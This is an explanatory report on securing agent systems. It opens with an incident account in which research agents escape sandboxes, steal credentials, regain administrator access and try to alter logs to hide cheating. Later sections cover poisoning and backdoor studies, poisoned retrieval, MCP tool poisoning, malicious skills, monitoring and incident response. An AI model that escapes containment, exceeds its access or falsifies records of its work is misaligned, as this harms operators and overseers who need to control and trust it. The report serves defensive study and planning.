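| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The Artifactory outage, then signs of an administrator-level compromise | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
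| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

The staff who handled the June alert had found the message board, but the managers responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

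Between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store. They also escaped an Artifactory container through a publicly known kernel flaw, the usual weakness of containers, and took control of the host machine. In a separate run that day, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of its cache. The July rebuild had not prevented this because agents stole the key a week later, on 13 July.

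Agents sometimes tried to alter the logs of their own work to hide their cheating, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the copies its graders and monitors use.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut off outgoing network access for its research sandboxes, required every run to use a small virtual machine, and removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

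The lasting changes address the gap between the sandbox and its supporting services. High-risk runs may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached-access service for specific tasks that need it. The sandbox and the cluster around it each enforce network limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised service from altering them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact, and using its own models to look for new gaps.

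OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests, the system prompt and surrounding software from its products reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It says the system that now monitors models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI designed the tests after it knew what had happened. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts, which matters when a company runs thousands of agents.

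### A familiar failure or a new kind of attacker?

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the incident was mainly an operational failure of a kind security engineers have known for decades. OpenAI put a service with internet access inside the boundary and let every agent write to it. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that an attacker will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add further barriers behind them.

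Many details support this view. The message board did not depend on any flaw, and the shared credential gave agents their first route to administrator control. Staff found warning signs weeks before the breach. The weaknesses outside OpenAI were also ordinary: tokens on public pages, an application without authentication, and a data processor that could run code. A diagram showing which sandboxes could reach which services would probably have revealed the biggest problem before the first test.

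*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes a different lesson from Hugging Face, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A skilled person could have found the same flaws. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the agents could replace a failed path faster than a human team could, then pass on whatever worked. They found several unknown flaws in one product, and escaped again about a day after testing resumed on a service OpenAI had just repaired. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

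Horatau's account explains the cause better. If the package service had had no route to the internet and no write access, the agents couldn't have used it to get online or to exchange messages, however capable they were. It's less certain that this would have contained them, because they had also taken over a virtual machine and later a host, and nobody knows what else they would have found with those routes closed.

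The agents' speed mainly makes it riskier to leave such weaknesses in place. Many companies have shared logins and overly permissive internal services, and some have probably avoided trouble because few attackers had the patience to try every path. That protection is disappearing. Willison goes further and concludes that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if one exists. The incident doesn't quite establish that, since it shows where agents succeeded but not which flaws they missed.

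### Containing the whole environment

Containment has to cover everything the code can reach, including shared services, and should not depend on a single control. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and now wants several independent controls for each security goal. Two controls are independent only if one failure can't defeat both. A firewall and a sandbox that accept the same administrator's password don't meet that standard, because one stolen password could defeat both.

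In the invoice system, the analyst's code should run in a small virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials, and the company should delete the machine after each invoice. The code shouldn't write to the shared notes store either. The runtime can pass on the one result needed, such as whether the total matches, after checking that it is a plain yes or no.

The company can check the design on paper before testing it with attacks. It should assume that an attacker fully controls the analyst's virtual machine and list every service the machine can still contact. It should then assume that the attacker also controls each of those services, and repeat the process from there. If any path reaches the bank, the bank tool's limit on accounts must rely on a credential that nothing on that path can read.

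## Protecting models, data and third-party components before use

A sandbox limits what the analyst's code can reach, but other people made most of what the invoice company's system uses, including its models, contracts and MCP servers. Someone who alters one of these components can affect the system before a clerk types anything. Ordinary supply-chain checks can show that a component is the one its publisher released, but they are much less able to show that it is safe.

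| Component | Who can alter it | What an alteration can do | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish text that developers collect from the web | Give the model a hidden behaviour | Few that a buyer can make; limits on tool calls contain the harm |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors, and suppliers whose documents become examples | Give the model a hidden behaviour | Records of who supplied each example, and tests after training |
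| Model files | The publisher, and anyone who converts or rehosts them | Run code on loading, or change how the model behaves | A format that can't hold code, and a signature over every file |
| Retrieval documents | Anyone who can add or edit one | Supply false facts or planted instructions | Approval before indexing, and comparison with a trusted record |
| Prompts and templates | Developers, and anyone who gets write access to them | Change every later run | Code review and signatures |
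| MCP servers | Their maintainers and operators | Mislead the model through a tool description, or run harmful code | A fixed version, and comparison with the approved description |
| Agent skills | Their publishers | Make the agent install malware or hand over passwords | Review, and a trial run in a sandbox |
| Ordinary packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | Run code on installation or use | Fixed versions, hashes and vulnerability scans |

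### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning is the malicious alteration of a model's training data. It can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

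The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

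The study doesn't show that a stranger could take over a commercial agent by publishing 250 web pages. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing money. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Studies from 2026 fill some of these gaps.

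**Getting into the data.** Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker who targets a random web page through its public comments would get text into a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting any. The estimate multiplies the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive text extraction, and the share that then pass developers' filters:

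0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived the clean training. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

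| Model size (parameters) | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker plants the trigger in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the planted trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document figure therefore shouldn't be applied to backdoors that make agents act.

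The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models favour one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% at 709 million parameters. The two teams planted different behaviours, and all their models were far smaller than those companies buy.

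Filtering the training data helps, but some poison gets through. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived eleven data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend also auditing the model after training.

The invoice company can't inspect the text its vendor trained on, but it controls its own fine-tuning examples. Because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding clean examples is a weak defence. The company would do better to limit how many examples any one supplier can contribute, although nobody has established a safe number.

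### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Normal tests are not enough to find a backdoor in a model before use, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) show in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned small open-weight agents to send a user's credentials to an attacker under one condition and to behave normally otherwise. When the condition held, the agents made the malicious tool call on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies almost never mentioned it. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored about the same on average as the original model.

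The attacker in this experiment publishes the model and controls all of its fine-tuning, a much stronger position than an outsider's. Even so, across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Three detection methods worked, each requiring different access:

- A monitor checks each tool call before it runs. Anyone who operates the agent can use one.
- Raising the randomness of the model's output can make the malicious call appear without its trigger. This requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
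- An auditor can compare the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. This requires the training recipe, so it suits the sites that distribute models better than their users.

The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an accounts department whose agents make 800 tool calls a day would get about 14 false alarms daily. All the malicious calls in the test contained the same command, so the monitor may not detect others as reliably. It is still the most practical of the three for the invoice company, because it can also catch harmful calls caused by prompt injection.

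### Model files that run code

A malicious model file can do harm as soon as someone loads it, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights takes effect only when the model runs. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, studied pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python executes to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can call almost any function, so loading the file can run code that the file's author wrote.

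SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a model's weights and no executable instructions. The data cannot become a command, much as in a parameterised query. But in March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files.

Companies that need a pickle file commonly protect themselves with a scanner or a restricted loader. Scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues got two test files past leading scanners. A restricted loader permits only approved functions, which is safer but blocks some legitimate models. PyTorch's restricted loader failed on at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories the researchers sampled, and some software libraries turn it off to avoid such failures. Kellas and colleagues built a loader, PickleBall, that works out which functions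 each library's models need. It blocked all the malicious files in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

Where a safe format is available, using it is simpler. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, recommends formats that can't execute code and notes that they rarely have significant downsides. However, a safe format protects only the loading step, so a SafeTensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor.

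### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a downloaded model's hash matches the published one, the file is the same one the publisher hashed. An attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the hash too, so publishers also sign their files with a private key. A valid signature proves that someone with that key signed those exact files.

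A hash or signature doesn't prove that a file was harmless to begin with. NCSC-NZ notes that, for data, these checks can't detect changes made before publication.

Model signing is becoming more common. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that works with any model format, and NVIDIA now signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Signatures only protect users if they are checked, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing them when a server downloads a model is still a manual job.

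*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files. A template arranges the system prompt and messages into the text that the model receives, so an attacker can alter the model's behaviour through the template without changing the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at run time prevents this attack.

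The company should protect its own prompts in the same way. A developer who adds a sentence to the payments agent's system prompt changes how the agent handles every later invoice. A second person should therefore review the change, as with any change to the code.

A company that runs a model on its own machines often downloads a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy. That person can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy faithfully reproduces the original.

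A buyer could check that a quantised model came from the signed original by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of quantised models and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The missing records seem to be the main obstacle, since they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying the missing settings for four repositories. A company with technical staff can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and converting it itself.

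### Poisoned documents in the retrieval index

Poisoning a retrieval index is easier than poisoning a model because the attacker only has to add a document, and no training is needed. The attacker can tailor the document to a question they expect someone to ask. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

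In the invoice system, a dishonest supplier could submit a contract amendment that raises the price of a carton from €16 to €19. The analyst finds the amendment, multiplies 400 by 19 and confirms an invoice for €7,600, which is €1,200 too much. A filter for prompt injection would probably miss the false price, just as it would probably miss a false account number.

The best check is to control what enters the index. Staff could approve each contract before it is indexed and accept an amendment only if both parties have signed it. Each passage should keep its source and date so that the analyst's software can distinguish an approved contract from an email attachment. For payments, the order database is a better source of prices than any retrieved text.

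### Access rights that don't reach the index

An index can also leak documents without any attack. Suppose the indexing software reads the company's files through an account that can open all of them, and copies their text into the index without the access rights. A clerk who asks about carton prices may then get an answer based on a contract that the clerk isn't allowed to open.

To prevent this, the software has to carry the access rights into the index:

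1. When it indexes a document, it stores the list of people who may open that document with every passage.
2. When an agent searches, the software identifies the user the agent is working for and removes any passage that this user may not open. It does this before the model sees the results.
3. When someone loses access to a document, the software updates the list for each of its passages.

Telling the model to keep confidential passages secret does not replace the second step, because planted text may cause it to reveal them. As with payments, the search has to stay within both the clerk's and the analyst's access rights.

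Updates take time, so the lists in the index can be out of date. For sensitive documents, the software can check the current rights in the original system during the search, although this is slower.

The restrictions should then apply to whatever the agent writes. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. An analyst's summary of a confidential contract should therefore stay confidential when the analyst saves it to the shared notes.

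### MCP tools that change after approval

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies. The attack works by influencing the model, so the attacker doesn't need to change the tool's code. In a rug pull, the server's operator waits until users have approved a harmless tool and then alters it.

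The invoice company can guard against altered descriptions by storing a hash of each tool's name, description and input format when it approves the tool. The runtime checks the hash at every connection and blocks a changed tool until someone has reviewed it. This doesn't detect new code behind an unchanged description. To prevent unreviewed code changes, the company can run a fixed version of the server on its own machines. If another firm runs the server, the company can only limit the data and permissions it gives the server.

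Many servers are vulnerable without being malicious, but estimates of how many vary widely because researchers count different things. *Same Name, Different Server* cites one scan that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and another that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or about 1.2%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tests of 414 live servers on the internet, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities.

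Most known flaws are of familiar types. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 public records and confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities. Most were rated critical or high severity, and most involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

Checking tools one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a tool that writes files and a tool that runs them may each pass a review, but together they let an attacker run code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scan of 10,121 servers for such chains and for flaws in single tools. Of the 27,123 reports the scan produced, the researchers checked 150 and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. Whenever the invoice company gives an agent a new tool, it should therefore review all of that agent's tools together.

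### Malicious skills

Agent skills combine written instructions with scripts, and anyone can publish them on open marketplaces. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack campaign on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. An attacker needed only a description file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

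*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found that 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This is mostly conventional malware delivered in a new way. Preventing agents from installing software should block much of it.

Scanning at installation is less useful for skills than for packages. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, but a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task, when stealing a password can look like part of logging in. Testers should therefore run the skill on realistic tasks in a sandbox, with fake credentials, and record what it tries to access.

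Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend on what each study counts. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts only skills confirmed to behave maliciously. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide their purpose from those that openly advertise it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) includes skills that look suspicious, and *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit that looked for vulnerabilities, whether or not the skill's author meant harm.

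| Source | Skills examined | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with a hidden malicious purpose | 0.06% |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | About 6,300 | 206 malicious and 132 suspicious | 5.4% |
| Audit cited by *SkillProbe* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |

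The first two shares are best read as minimums, since the researchers couldn't examine every skill closely. Even a share of 0.16% is a concern, because one malicious skill can steal every password the agent can read. A skill's popularity is no protection either, according to *Beyond Maliciousness*. The marketplaces removed all 157 confirmed skills after the researchers reported them, but removal doesn't help anyone whose passwords the skills had already stolen. The invoice company should use only skills that its own staff have reviewed.

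### Ordinary packages

Agents, MCP servers and skills all rely on ordinary software packages, so the established checks apply fully. The company should list its packages, pin their versions, verify their hashes and scan them for known flaws. NCSC-NZ describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Pinning versions would have protected companies that already had a clean copy, but it also delays security fixes, so the company needs a regular process for approving updates.

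### From provenance to deletion

Official guidance combines these checks to cover each component from its source to its removal. NSA's ten practices include tracking where data came from, verifying hashes, signing revisions, controlling access and deleting data securely. Most of these practices would also suit any important database. The March 2026 guidance extends the scope to models, software, hardware and outside services.

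| Control | Ordinary supply-chain or data practice | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Record where software came from and who changed it | Record the sources of training examples, and which models derive from which |
| Signed artefacts | Sign software and verify it before installation | Cover weights, templates, prompts and datasets |
| Bill of materials | List packages and their versions | List models and datasets too |
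| Access rights | Restrict who may open each document | Attach the restrictions to every passage in the index |
| Staged updates | Test a new version, release it gradually and keep the old one | Repeat tests of behaviour, even if the company's code hasn't changed |
| Deletion | Erase files and retired drives | Remove indexed passages, and replace models that learned from the data |

**Provenance.** NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only provenance record. It also advises buyers to ask model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is worth requesting but offers limited protection, because a developer that failed to detect poisoned data could still honestly provide it.

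A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI version. For each model, the list should include its producer, version, hash and the earlier models it came from. For each dataset, it should include the origin, hash, sensitivity and collection methods. The list should also describe how data moves through the system, including the protocols that agents use to communicate.

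If a dataset is found to be poisoned, the invoice company could use this list to find every agent whose model was trained on it. The list doesn't detect poisoning, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that it isn't sufficient on its own. Its minimum contents are voluntary. The group considered including an entry for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, so the company should add its own record of which tools each agent can use.

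**Staged updates.** NCSC-NZ advises holding outside data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests, and keeping a register of approved model versions. Before the invoice company replaces the reader's model, it could test the new version on old invoices and known attacks. The new version could then read live invoices alongside the old one, without affecting payments, until staff are satisfied with the results.

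A company that uses a model over the internet never receives the model's files, so it can't check their hashes or formats. It can ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed version and give notice of any changes, and it can repeat its tests after each change.

To fully delete a poisoned or expired contract, the company has to remove the file from its folder, delete its passages from the index, and find and delete any summaries that agents saved in the notes store. This is much easier if each passage and note carries the original document's identifier.

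Deleting a contract is harder once a model has been trained on it, because the company can't simply remove it from the model's weights. The most dependable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before that training and repeat the fine-tuning without the contract. The company can do this only if it has kept that version and a record of the training examples.

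## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an incident

To remove a poisoned contract and everything derived from it, a company first has to notice the poisoning and work out which agents it influenced. Both tasks depend on records made while the agents were running. Staff can't rely on reconstructing what happened later, because a model may respond differently to the same input and its explanations of its own actions are unreliable.

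### What to record

In the invoice system, the runtime should write a log entry for every message, tool call and change to shared memory. Each entry needs:

- an identifier for the task, which stays the same as the work passes from agent to agent
- the sender and receiver, with the versions of the models and prompts they were using
- the origin of the data, meaning the email, document or database record it came from, and the earlier entries it drew on
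- the exact arguments and result of any tool call, including calls that the runtime refused
- the permissions used, meaning which token the agent presented and for whom it was acting
- any approval, with the approver's name and the values that were on the screen.

The log should identify access tokens without containing them, because anyone who stole the log could use the tokens that were still valid. The runtime should also keep the log where no agent can change it. An agent's own account of its work can't replace the log, because the account may repeat whatever an attacker planted.

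### One email, counted twice

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends a PDF invoice for 400 cartons it never delivered and writes in it that the warehouse has received them. The account number, price and quantity match the company's records, so the limits on payments don't stop the transfer.

| Entry | Agent | What the agent's own log contains | Earlier entries it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Opened the supplier's email | None |
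| 2 | Reader | Saved a note that the cartons had arrived | 1 |
| 3 | Reader | Told the coordinator that the cartons had arrived | 1 |
| 4 | Analyst | Found the delivery in the company's notes and confirmed the total | 2 |
| 5 | Coordinator | Received two matching confirmations and requested payment | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Payments agent | Scheduled €6,400 to the account on file | 5 |

Someone who read each agent's log separately would find nothing wrong. The analyst consulted the company's own notes and did the sum correctly, and the coordinator waited until two agents agreed. The fault is visible only in the joined trace, which links the entries across agents. Entries 3 and 4 both lead back to entry 1, so the two confirmations repeat one claim by the supplier, and nobody checked the warehouse's records. Software could catch this by counting confirmations with the same origin as one.

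A link shows only a possible influence, because the runtime records which text was in the analyst's context when the analyst confirmed the delivery, but not which part of that text the model relied on. To test the influence, investigators can rerun the step without the note and see whether the confirmation disappears. They should do this several times, because the output varies.

Practice in this area is still at an early stage. Yang and colleagues found almost no evaluations that mapped how events depended on one another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that need further work.

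### Detection methods and false alarms

The simplest way to detect an incident is to check actions against a rule. For example, the company could require a delivery record in the warehouse database for every payment. This check would have caught the false invoice however convincing the PDF was, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

Anomaly detection flags messages that differ from the usual pattern, such as one sent to an agent that the sender has never contacted before. In the experiment by Paul and Nandy, such a monitor was the best single defence against manipulation of the coordinator. The monitor would probably have missed the false delivery, because the agents exchanged their usual messages in their usual order.

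A language model can also review the trace and judge whether the actions make sense. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, point out that a filter outside the runtime sees only the proposed tool call and not the planted text that led to it. Their system works inside the runtime. It labels each piece of text with its source and a level of trust, then checks each call in up to three steps:

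1. A set of rules gives the call a risk score between 0 and 1. Deleting a database scores 0.95, for instance. The software allows calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores and passes the rest to the next step.
2. A separate model reads the call and the agent's recent reasoning, and classifies the call as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
3. If the answer is uncertain, the model considers whether the user's request or a planted instruction is the more likely cause.

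Across five attack scenarios, Lin and colleagues report that the whole system reduced attack success by about 42% on average and unsafe behaviour by about 38%. If these are relative reductions, more than half of the attacks that worked before still worked. The default trust labels are also a weak point for multi-agent systems, because tool results start with low trust but messages from other agents start with medium trust, the same as the user's own requests. Unless a filter flagged it, the supplier's claim would become more trusted because the reader agent repeated it.

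A model that reviews traces can be fooled by text in them. US agencies warn developers not to rely solely on AI to monitor other AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

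Few studies publish both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and a false-alarm rate that looks low can still be a problem. Take the tool-call monitor tested by Pallakonda and colleagues, with its false-alarm rate of 1.73%. Suppose the accounts department's agents make 800 calls on each of 250 working days, and 20 of those 200,000 calls are malicious:

false alarms = 0.0173 × 199,980 ≈ 3,460

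Even if the monitor catches all 20 malicious calls, staff will investigate about 173 false alarms for each real one, so they are unlikely to stay attentive for long. The company could have the monitor hold only calls that move money or send data outside, and save the other alarms for a second check.

### Stopping the system and restarting it

Much of a good response is preparation. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends listing every identity, key and delegation token beforehand and mapping where data flows, including retrieval sources. Saul also recommends a decision tree showing what staff can isolate without halting the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

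When the invoice company suspects an attack, it should take these steps:

1. **Halt the runs.** The runtime stops calling the models, holds queued messages and cancels scheduled jobs. Asking the agents to stop isn't enough, since a deceived agent may carry on. This step comes first partly because an agent that suddenly loses a permission may look for another way to finish its task, as the coordinators did in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues. Staff should copy the agents' contexts and running machines before deleting anything.
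2. **Revoke the credentials.** An attacker may have copied tokens that still work after the agents stop. The bank token should go first, and staff also have to cancel any tokens that agents obtained by exchanging an earlier one.
3. **Cut network access.** A program that an agent started can keep running after the agent has stopped. Staff should block its connections to the internet and to internal services that have their own route out. Revocation comes earlier because a thief can use a stolen token from a computer outside the company's network, but different people can do both at nearly the same time.
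4. **Quarantine the memory and indexes.** Agents lose access to the notes store, the contract index and any caches. Investigators keep copies as evidence.
5. **Undo what can be undone.** Staff can cancel a scheduled transfer until the bank executes it. After that they can only ask for the money back. They can't unsend an email, so they have to warn whoever received it.
6. **Check that the bad influence is gone.** This means tracing what the planted text reached and testing the cleaned system.
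7. **Restart in stages.** The reader could return first, with new credentials and no influence on payments. The payments agent should come back last, and a person should approve every transfer until staff are satisfied.

Revocation is easy to get wrong. Sleuthifer's *Containment in Microsoft 365* explains that disabling an account and resetting its password doesn't remove an intruder, because tokens issued at sign-in can keep working. Many companies also leave exposed credentials active for years. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets the security company GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. As the title suggests, owners hesitate to cancel a key when they don't know what depends on it. A list like Saul's would help, as would giving each agent its own key.

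Speed matters more now that attackers also use agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covers December guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Automatic responses are the quickest, but an automatic stop gives attackers an easy way to disrupt the system. If any suspicious email shuts down all five agents, a stranger can keep real suppliers from getting paid by sending one. The company could instead suspend one task or remove only the payment tool.

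The system designed by Lin and colleagues has five levels of restriction. It moves to a stricter level when it detects an attack and relaxes again after a period without trouble. However, a quiet period is poor evidence of recovery if the attacker has planted a note that affects only next month's invoice.

### Why deleting the email is not enough

By the time somebody detects the false delivery, the supplier's claim may have spread well beyond the email. Suppose this has happened:

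- The reader's note says that the cartons arrived.
- A weekly summary, based on that note and others, describes the supplier as reliable.
- The coordinator has saved a plan for paying this supplier, which skips the delivery check.
- The coordinator has created a new agent for month-end work and given it the plan as its instructions.

Deleting the email leaves the note, the summary, the plan and the new agent unchanged, and deleting the note as well still leaves the other three. A search for the supplier's original wording won't find them, because each step rephrased or condensed the one before, and the plan doesn't mention the cartons at all.

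A better method is to use the joined trace, starting from the email's entry and following the links forward to everything that drew on the email, directly or indirectly. Investigators should include the contexts of halted agents, because an agent that resumes its old conversation brings the claim back.

This can produce a very long list. If three later runs read each note, and each run writes one new note, four rounds of this produce

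3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 notes

Most of the notes are probably harmless, but staff can't tell which from the links. If there are only a few, they can read each one and rebuild it from trusted records. Otherwise it's safer to restore a copy of the whole store from before the email arrived and add back what the company can verify, although some legitimate work will be lost.

Lin and colleagues' system regularly saves the agent's state, including its memory, and automatically restores a saved state when it confirms an attack. This works well if the system detects the attack quickly. If detection takes three weeks, every copy saved in that time may contain the planted claim, so the company also has to keep older copies. Restoring the notes store also doesn't undo any fine-tuning the company has done on the compromised notes.

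Staff can then test the restored system with invoices like the one that caused the trouble. One clean result means little. If some remaining influence still changes one decision in ten, and the tests are independent, the chance that 29 of them reveal it at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

An influence that changes one decision in a hundred would take about 300 tests to detect. The company therefore needs the trace as well as the tests, and should keep the rule about warehouse records regardless of the test results.

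### The October 2026 practices

In mid-October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on incidents in which agents overstep their operator's limits although nobody told them to. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had all disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

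| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

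The practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

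This definition leaves out much of what the invoice company has to worry about. If a planted sentence makes the payments agent send money to a thief, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. It is a control incident if the same agent splits a payment to get around a €5,000 limit without being told to. The distinction helps find the cause, because removing planted text won't fix an agent that evades limits by itself. But the company often won't know the cause when the alarm goes off, so its first steps should be the same in both cases.

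A press release from NSA (2026) could cause confusion because it describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That description seems to include the planted sentence.

Several of the preparations in the guidance would suit an ordinary company. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, limits on how agents communicate, severity scores, regular drills, and a written policy that software can enforce automatically when a defined problem occurs. They advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. According to Johnson, they also want executives who know the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This would make it harder for a team under deadline pressure to resume too early.

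The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too much on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Research groups and security firms probably each miss things that the other would notice.

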